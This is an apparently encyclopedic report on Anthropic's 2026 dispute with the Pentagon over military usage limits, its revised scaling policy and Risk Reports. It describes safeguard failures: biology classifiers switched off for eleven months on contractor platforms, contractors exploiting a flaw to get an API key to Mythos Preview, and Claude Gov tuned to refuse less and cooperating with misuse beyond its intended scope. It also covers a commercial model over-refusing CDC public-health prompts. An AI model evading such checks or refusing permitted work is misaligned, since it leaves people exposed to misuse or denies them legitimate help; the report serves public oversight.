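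Anthropic's usage policy became more specific. The 2024 text banned producing or designing weapons in general. By September 2025 the weapons section also named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that new wording on surveillance clarified the rules for law enforcement without changing what they allowed.

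| Policy in force | Weapons | Surveillance | Government and military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No designing or producing weapons | No tracking, profiling or biometric monitoring of people without consent | Exceptions by contract, at Anthropic's judgment |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No developing, buying or using weapons | Limits on facial recognition and live biometric identification | National security and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
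| Google, December 2024 | Covered by a general ban on dangerous or illegal activity | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | No separate ban |
| xAI, January 2025 | No biological or chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction | General ban on violating privacy | No separate ban |

Anthropic later told the court that its policy had "always prohibited" lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and mass surveillance of Americans. The 2024 text names neither, but it bans designing weapons, tracking people without their consent, and "battlefield management applications". The tracking ban fairly clearly covers mass surveillance. The text covers autonomous killing less clearly, because an officer who lets a model pick targets isn't designing a weapon, and whether that counts as battlefield management is arguable. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force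 since November 2026, addresses this by naming software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". These bans apply to customers that have not been granted an exception.

### What was public about testing

Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but its announcement gave no results and did not specify which safety level applied. The level matters because the 2024 exceptions covered only ASL-2 models, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 two weeks earlier. If Claude Gov was built on Opus 4, either the exceptions did not apply to it or Anthropic had changed the rule.

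Anthropic's scaling policy covers all of its models, and a classified network could well meet the policy's ASL-3 criterion on trusted users through vetting and physical security. But the public system card for a general model is a poor guide to a version whose refusals the developer has deliberately changed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar gap because it exempted most fine-tuned models, which would ordinarily include a custom government version of a model below the High threshold.

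Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Testing whether a model knows nuclear secrets is probably possible only in such an environment, because the correct answers are classified.

### The case for special terms, and the case against

Usage rules written for the public suit government agencies poorly. The law lets an intelligence service read foreign communications without consent, but Anthropic's ordinary policy would forbid Claude to help. Agencies also answer to inspectors general, congressional committees and, for some surveillance, a special court, none of which oversees private customers. A developer that insisted on reading agencies' prompts would become a target for foreign spy services. An agency that can't get usable terms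 can turn to another vendor or to open-weight models with no vendor conditions.

Critics object mainly to the secrecy. ConductAtlas' *Governmental Customer AUP Carve-Out* warned that published bans on weapons and surveillance may not apply to government customers, and that nobody has to disclose which exceptions exist. This describes the clause correctly, although the exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 left the weapons ban in place. Official oversight addresses the secrecy only partly at best, because a congressional committee may not know that the software an agency bought from Palantir contains Claude, let alone what the model refuses.

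"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it seems. Anthropic argued in its complaint that Congress wrote the surveillance statutes before anyone could analyse data about millions of people at this speed, so a practice can be legal because no legislator imagined it. The government can reply that Congress, not a supplier, should fill such gaps. That is a strong argument against letting a company veto military operations, but a weaker one against publishing the terms. Anthropic's June 2024 announcement listed what it would and would not allow without revealing any operation.

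## The dispute over military usage limits, 2026

At the start of 2026, the Defense Department was using Claude Gov under the looser usage terms that Anthropic allowed for national security work, and it wanted the remaining restrictions removed. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human oversight. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

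### From negotiation to ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Judge Rita Lin drew on emails and sworn statements that were mostly undisputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging draft terms in December 2025. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

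Amodei gave a separate reason for each limit. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His concern about surveillance was partly legal, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and partly technical, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

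Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against these uses in democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

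Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The order to stop using Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

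Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the ban as Hegseth wrote it would have stopped all three from hosting Claude, even for ordinary businesses. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of his order.

Within hours, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the personnel office blocked access to it. The nuclear security agency later sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the orders meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

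The department prepared the formal justification afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The appeals court dates this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

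In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also cited the company's hostility in the press and one of its executives questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

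### Two laws and two courts

The department relied on two laws and, according to Mayer Brown (2026), notified Anthropic of each designation in a separate letter. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power, but challenges to its use skip the district court and go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

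| Date in 2026 | Court | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Section 3252 designation and the two 27 February orders | Lin blocked them while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Designation under the 2018 act | Court refused to suspend it |
| 27 August | District court, California | Same as in March | Anthropic won on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Designation under the 2018 act | Court upheld it, 2 to 1 |

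In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage, not open argument over contract terms. The department had broken its own rules as well. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, but the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

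The government changed its argument during the case. In mid-March, Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer, the government argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin rejected only a few of Anthropic's claims, including one that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also confirmed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

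The appeals court was more deferential. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

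The same two judges formed the majority in September, and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the act and the Constitution.

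The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they suggest different answers on whether a supplier must be hostile to count as a risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the majority gave the secretary power over all contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words point to other threats. If a model's unpredictability is enough to make its developer a risk, the department could exclude any AI developer on the same ground.

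Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, asking the full court to hear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

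At the start of December, Anthropic was therefore still excluded from the department's supply chain under the 2018 act. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer had said the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. Defence contractors can still use Claude for unrelated commercial work. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that the Pentagon could still forbid this by other means.

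### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. The excerpts it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, subject to three kinds of limits.

After criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording to the contract itself in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

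The weapons clause bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where existing law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

The remaining limits are technical: cloud-only deployment, classifiers that OpenAI runs itself, and OpenAI staff with security clearances. A cloud-only model cannot run on board a drone, for example.

Less is public about the others. Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. In April, Google reached an agreement that reportedly allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

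| Developer | Basic rule | Limits in the contract | Limits that rest on existing law or policy | Developer's technical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until March 2026 | Usage policy with exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Other permitted uses must be lawful | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Human control of weapons only where rules already require it | Cloud only; OpenAI's own classifiers; cleared staff |
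| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Statement that the model is not intended for the two disputed uses without human oversight | Google cannot veto lawful operations | Reportedly must adjust its filters at the government's request |
| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | None known | All known limits | Not public |

### Should a supplier limit lawful operations?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, on the principle that elected leaders and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of critical technology leaves the military unsure whether it can rely on that technology. The best evidence for this is Michael's account of a meeting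 on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit, which an officer could hardly do in the middle of an operation.

But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say in operations beyond its usage policy. A commander who broke one of the limits would have breached a contract, but Claude would have kept working. The government's principle is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur, particularly while Michael was still trying to sign a contract with it.

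The department and its cloud providers could test Anthropic's claim about reliability. They already test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and could check whether it makes too many mistakes with targets. Anthropic probably knows more than they do about how its models fail, which is a reason to listen to it. But a limit based on reliability should lapse once a model is good enough. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and better models would not remove that objection. It is entitled to this view, but the government has no particular reason to defer to a company on a moral question.

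Its argument about surveillance law is harder to answer. American agencies have bought personal data from commercial brokers that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and a model can combine these records on a large scale. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic. Until Congress closes such gaps, a supplier's contract may be one of the few limits.

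Critics of the other contracts, including Amodei, say that a limit which only restates the law adds nothing. In an internal memo that The Information published and the government later submitted to the court, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The criticism is largely right about autonomous weapons. The department's policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. If a court accepted that reading, the clause would have some force of its own. It would also give OpenAI grounds to end the contract over a breach, which a law alone would not.

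The surveillance clause goes further than existing law because it covers purchased data. Its weak point is the word "intentionally", since an agency could collect a great deal about Americans while looking for someone else.

### Whether a developer could detect a breach

Anthropic had clear rules but could not check whether anyone followed them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but according to the district court's order, Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring cannot block an answer. Anthropic would learn of a breach only from a partner, a whistleblower, a journalist or an official inquiry. The executive who questioned an operation did raise it with a software supplier, but a company can't rely on such reports.

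OpenAI has a better chance if its safeguards work as it describes. If an office asked a model to summarise the movements of two million Americans, one at a time, each request would look like ordinary analysis, but a system that counts requests about people in the United States could detect the total. It could not determine whether a court had approved the search. An employee with a security clearance would have to ask the department, which might reply that the operation was lawful and that OpenAI had no right to the details.

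Use in autonomous weapons would be harder to detect. Software that controls a drone could send images to a model in the cloud and act on the answer. A classifier might recognise a possible target in the image, but any human approval of the strike would happen in another system, which OpenAI does not see. Testing the weapon before use would reveal more than reading its prompts, but only the department can run those tests.

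Neither company's safety framework settles these questions. The limits Anthropic defended were in its usage policy, and Lin treated them as purely contractual. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced with version 3.0 in the same month as the ultimatum, ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does the same and does not track surveillance or autonomous weapons. A model well below every threshold in these frameworks could still sort through the records of millions of people.

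### Civilian agencies and newer models

The demand for unrestricted lawful use spread beyond the military. In March 2026, GSA published a draft contract clause for AI services that would give civilian agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also bar AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. This could affect much more than the two uses in dispute with Anthropic, since developers also enforce their policies through refusal training and classifiers. Read literally, the clause could require a developer to switch off a biology classifier for an agency that has nothing to do with biology.

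The clause addresses a real problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for public health work. The government later cited the episode in court as a reason for distrust. Vetted access for particular agencies would fix such cases without removing the safeguards for every other agency, but it takes time to arrange, which an agency may not have during an outbreak.

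Trump's order did not keep Anthropic's newer models out of government for long. Lin's March ruling suspended it, and in April the company briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying the model around then. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic could not be trusted. In June, Anthropic and the administration reached a separate agreement that allowed the company to release its Fable and Mythos models after a shutdown over security concerns, but the agreement did not resolve the lawsuits. Other federal agencies were still using both models at the time of Lin's August ruling, according to TechSpot. A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Defense Department and its contractors,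 according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

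## Revised frameworks and the first Risk Reports, 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The new policy dropped the criterion on partners' environments and the clause on fine-tuning. Anthropic moved much of the detail into Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. In the first report, Anthropic disclosed more about clouds, government versions and fine-tuned copies than in its earlier safety documents, but it left out a group of its own platforms where the biology classifiers had been off for nine months.

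### From a fixed promise to a plan

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

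Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, no competitor is close, and Anthropic cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic later added that it might also pause in other cases.

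For models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, though the details may change. It recommends that every developer of such a model show that neither "usage of product surfaces" nor theft of the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

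"Product surfaces" probably includes the clouds, because Anthropic lists Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure as surfaces in its first Risk Report. If so, an argument that covered only Anthropic's own API would be incomplete. But Anthropic can now make one argument for all surfaces together, whereas under version 2.2 it had to document how its ASL-3 models met the criteria in partners' environments.

### What became of the partner and fine-tuning clauses

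In the changelog of version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a blog post for the reasons. None of the four later updates mentions partners or fine-tuning.

The closest Anthropic comes to explaining why it dropped the partner criterion is in an appendix. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future capability levels was "overly rigid", and it prefers to set out what a developer should have to argue. This explains why it no longer drafts detailed requirements for models that do not exist yet. It is a weaker reason for dropping the criterion, which applied to current models and prescribed no particular control. The criterion only required Anthropic to show that its safeguards worked on a partner's servers, which is the kind of argument it now prefers.

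Anthropic's fine-tuning checks continue outside the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the same data filter and automated tests for ASL-2 models, with the same few exceptions. When Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep to the description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It could therefore stop filtering customers' training data and still comply with the policy by disclosing this some months later. However, it says it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

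The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy, but the policy now contains much less to check a contract against. Anthropic publishes an analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it can wait for the next report to cover an existing model's move to another company's servers.

| Subject | Version 2.2, until February 2026 | Version 3.4, from July 2026 | Where the detail is now |
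|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' environments | At ASL-3, document how models meet the criteria there | No clause | Risk Report: the same test prompts sent to three platforms |
| Fine-tuning | Filter the data and test the tuned model | No clause | Risk Report: the same checks and exceptions |
| Safeguards that fall short | Restrict deployment | Report the change; a duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Risk Report: list of deviations |
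| Outside review | Yearly, of procedures only | The same, plus review of Risk Reports that cover highly capable models and have significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | Reviewers' own publications |

### What the February report disclosed

In 2025 Anthropic said its classifiers were consistent across environments but kept the supporting evidence confidential. According to the February report, Anthropic regularly sends identical sets of test prompts to AWS, Google Cloud and its own service, and checks that all three block the same content. This is much better evidence than a general assurance that the safeguards match. However, Anthropic published no results and did not include Azure in the test, although it lists Azure as a platform for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time.

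The test also does not measure how long each cloud takes to install a repaired classifier. Anthropic said the jailbreaks it had found privately, through its bug bounty and outside testers, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but gave no times for individual platforms. The delays may have done little harm, because Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025.

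Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological weapons because it had not found the results actionable enough. This monitoring had differed between clouds, so protection probably became more uniform partly because Anthropic did less on its own service. By August, Anthropic was arguing for more monitoring and for storing text from its most capable models so that it could look for patterns across requests.

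In the report, Anthropic also answers two questions about Claude Gov that it had left open in 2025. The main version was Claude Sonnet 4.5, lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic assigns a derived model the same safety level as its base, so this version is at ASL-3. The exceptions Anthropic announced for intelligence agencies in 2024 applied only to ASL-2 models, so it had apparently widened them.

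The second question was how narrowly Anthropic had reduced Claude Gov's refusals. In behavioural tests, the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond the behaviours Anthropic had meant to change. Anthropic saw little or no change in deception or sabotage. It acknowledged that the extra cooperation might matter for misuse, but did not consider it highly relevant to the sabotage assessment, which the tests were part of.

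Anthropic was willing to provide Claude Gov without classifiers on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, to as many authorised users as it could serve. It noted that millions of people hold the relevant clearances and that it did not "currently monitor usage" there. By comparison, one life sciences company could get up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Protection against misuse of Claude Gov therefore depends almost entirely on the government's vetting, its secure networks and any requests the model still refuses. These protect strongly against outsiders, but much less against a cleared employee who intends to misuse the model.

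Other fine-tuned models, tuned by Anthropic or by customers, ran on Anthropic's own service and on Bedrock. The most capable base model was Claude Haiku 4.5, an ASL-2 model, and Anthropic described their use as generally small-scale. The column on whether models might have dangerous unintended goals lists this group as "Not evaluated". The data filter and harmlessness tests are separate checks and could miss a model like the one Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. Anthropic considered the group low-risk because of its limited capabilities and use.

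### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The report's most serious disclosure about safeguards was that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers to provide human feedback for training. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026.

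According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 contractors had access to the model without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic said that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for people seeking known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

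The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. The review teams therefore received no alerts from these platforms, which is also what they would have seen if there had been no misuse.

A security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same cause. Neither account explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap closed in April, the same month an outside tip alerted the company to a different problem on the same platforms, so one investigation may have led to the other.

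Anthropic had kept the transcripts and reviewed them afterwards, using Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in every message that people had sent in the period. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 440 came from contractors. All but 62 of the contractor transcripts came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

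Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker could have spread questions over many short conversations. Anthropic itself assumes, in arguing for ASL-3, that an attacker needs only dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, or roughly eight a day for eleven months. The review would probably have caught openly dangerous questions but might have missed a series of innocent-looking ones unless Anthropic also grouped the transcripts by person.

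The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, in which it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now rates the risk at the time as low, one step higher, because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also thinks other, similar problems are more likely in light of the discovery.

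In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from very low to low. It did so for an unrelated reason, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

### The stolen key on the same platforms

The April tip concerned a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. The access path was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the path the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, or breach the company's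 core networks.

In February, Anthropic had considered the risk that an attacker would steal the API key of a customer exempt from the classifiers. It judged this unlikely because it vets such customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys. The contractors got much the same access through a platform where vendors did the vetting.

### Why the inventory missed the platforms

Anthropic said in February that it periodically inventoried its deployed models "across different surfaces" to check that its safeguards still worked. Its published table listed the commercial clouds, its own service and AWS's classified clouds. Anthropic classed the models used to produce training data as internal. Contractor platforms don't fit easily into either group, because their users are outsiders but not customers. The parity tests could not reveal the failure either, because Anthropic ran them only on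 the platforms it had named.

An easy remedy is to keep the switch for blocking separate from the switch for logging, and to regularly send known harmful inputs through a filter to check that it still works, as *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on engineering practice, recommends. Anthropic's tests on AWS and Google Cloud were already checks of this kind. A similar test on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the problem in the first week, but only if someone had recognized that those platforms needed testing.

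These were Anthropic's own data-collection systems, so the failure does not show that Amazon or Google left classifiers off. Anthropic chose the vendors, ran the infrastructure and could correct the setting itself. The same mistake could have been harder to investigate on a partner's platform. On a version of Bedrock that kept no text, for example, AWS could have turned the classifiers back on but would have had no conversations to review.

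The August report records one smaller inconsistency between services. Anthropic rewrites some of the text that Claude Fable 5 produces between steps of a task, to make it harder for rivals to train models on it. According to rud.is, a bug made this protection less effective on one deployment surface for a few days after the model's launch. Small faults like this are probably common when several services run the same model, and this one shows that Anthropic can detect and disclose them.

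Anthropic also warned that the attack surface for its model weights grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature. It listed ten measures against theft but redacted the caveats on six, so readers cannot tell whether any of those caveats concern a cloud partner.

### More disclosure, fewer duties

Supporters of the new approach can point out that Anthropic has disclosed more under it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic kept its document on partners' environments confidential. The new policy does not require such a document, but Anthropic has since publicly described its tests on two clouds, the missing monitoring of Claude Gov and the failure on the contractor platforms. Anthropic also now requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy cases in which its protections differed from those described in the previous report, and version 2.2 had no comparable public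 accounting.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They considered the Risk Reports valuable but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

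The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Before the change, an outsider could have asked Anthropic whether it had the required document for a partner's new cloud platform, and a missing one would have been a breach. Now Anthropic can answer that it will describe its safeguards in the next report, in as much detail as it chooses.

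The contractor failure is awkward for both sides. Version 2.2, in force for nine of the eleven months, allowed fewer safeguards for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, which is hard to reconcile with 50,000 people whom only vendors had vetted. This stricter text did not prevent the failure, and the yearly outside review covered procedures, so it was unlikely to find the problem. But the first report under the new system did not find it either. A reported deviation also does a company less harm than a broken commitment, which may be one reason Anthropic was willing to be so open.

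Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel weapons is a better test of the flexible approach. In version 3.0 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In May 2026 Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, saying this better matched the threat it had in mind. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic then judged the model to be below the new threshold but said that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the model might well have crossed the old threshold.

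The revision broadened the threshold in one respect. The old wording required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.4 includes weapons that could cause comparable damage. Still, a company that can redefine a threshold shortly before a model might reach it has not bound itself very tightly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, thezvi (2026) argued that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher, particularly in response to a pending event. He was also grateful for the disclosures and called the report "a moderately positive update overall".

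Independent checks could strengthen the new system, but few had taken place by August. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which does not cover clouds or government versions. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, but it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal documents. In a review that took 24 minutes, it judged the report largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism, but a developer's own model is no substitute for an independent reviewer.

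### Competition, measurement or new channels

Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite do not include cloud marketplaces, government networks or fine-tuning. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three others:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies were finished.
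- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the thresholds had not prompted the government action it had hoped for.
- Some protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide alone, such as security against the most skilled state hackers.

Competition links the second and third reasons. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reason to make promises about future models conditional on what rivals do, but it does not explain why Anthropic should stop documenting how current safeguards work on Bedrock, since documenting them would not require a pause. Anthropic also said it had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so it does not appear to have found the partner criterion too expensive.

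Anthropic may simply have cut the clause along with the detailed lists around it. The company also had a commercial interest in adding clouds without extra paperwork, but there is no evidence that this or the Pentagon dispute, which concerned the usage policy, influenced the rewrite.

Anthropic did add government use to its reasoning in one place, saying in both versions 3.0 and 3.4 that the danger of a misaligned model sabotaging an organisation may in time extend to AI systems "deployed within government". Its February report lists credible evidence about how a major government uses AI among the events that would make it reconsider its assessment. Anthropic does not monitor Claude Gov, so that evidence would have to come from someone else.

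Other developers' contractor platforms may have had the same gap. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that others would check for them, and The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

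## Mandatory data retention and the suspension of Fable 5, June to July 2026

Until June 2026, customers who used Claude on Bedrock could assume that nobody stored their text and that Anthropic never saw it. That changed for Anthropic's most capable models on 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5 and required every platform to keep all of the model's traffic for 30 days. Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model everywhere, and it stayed offline for almost three weeks.

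### Thirty days of storage on every platform

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing software.

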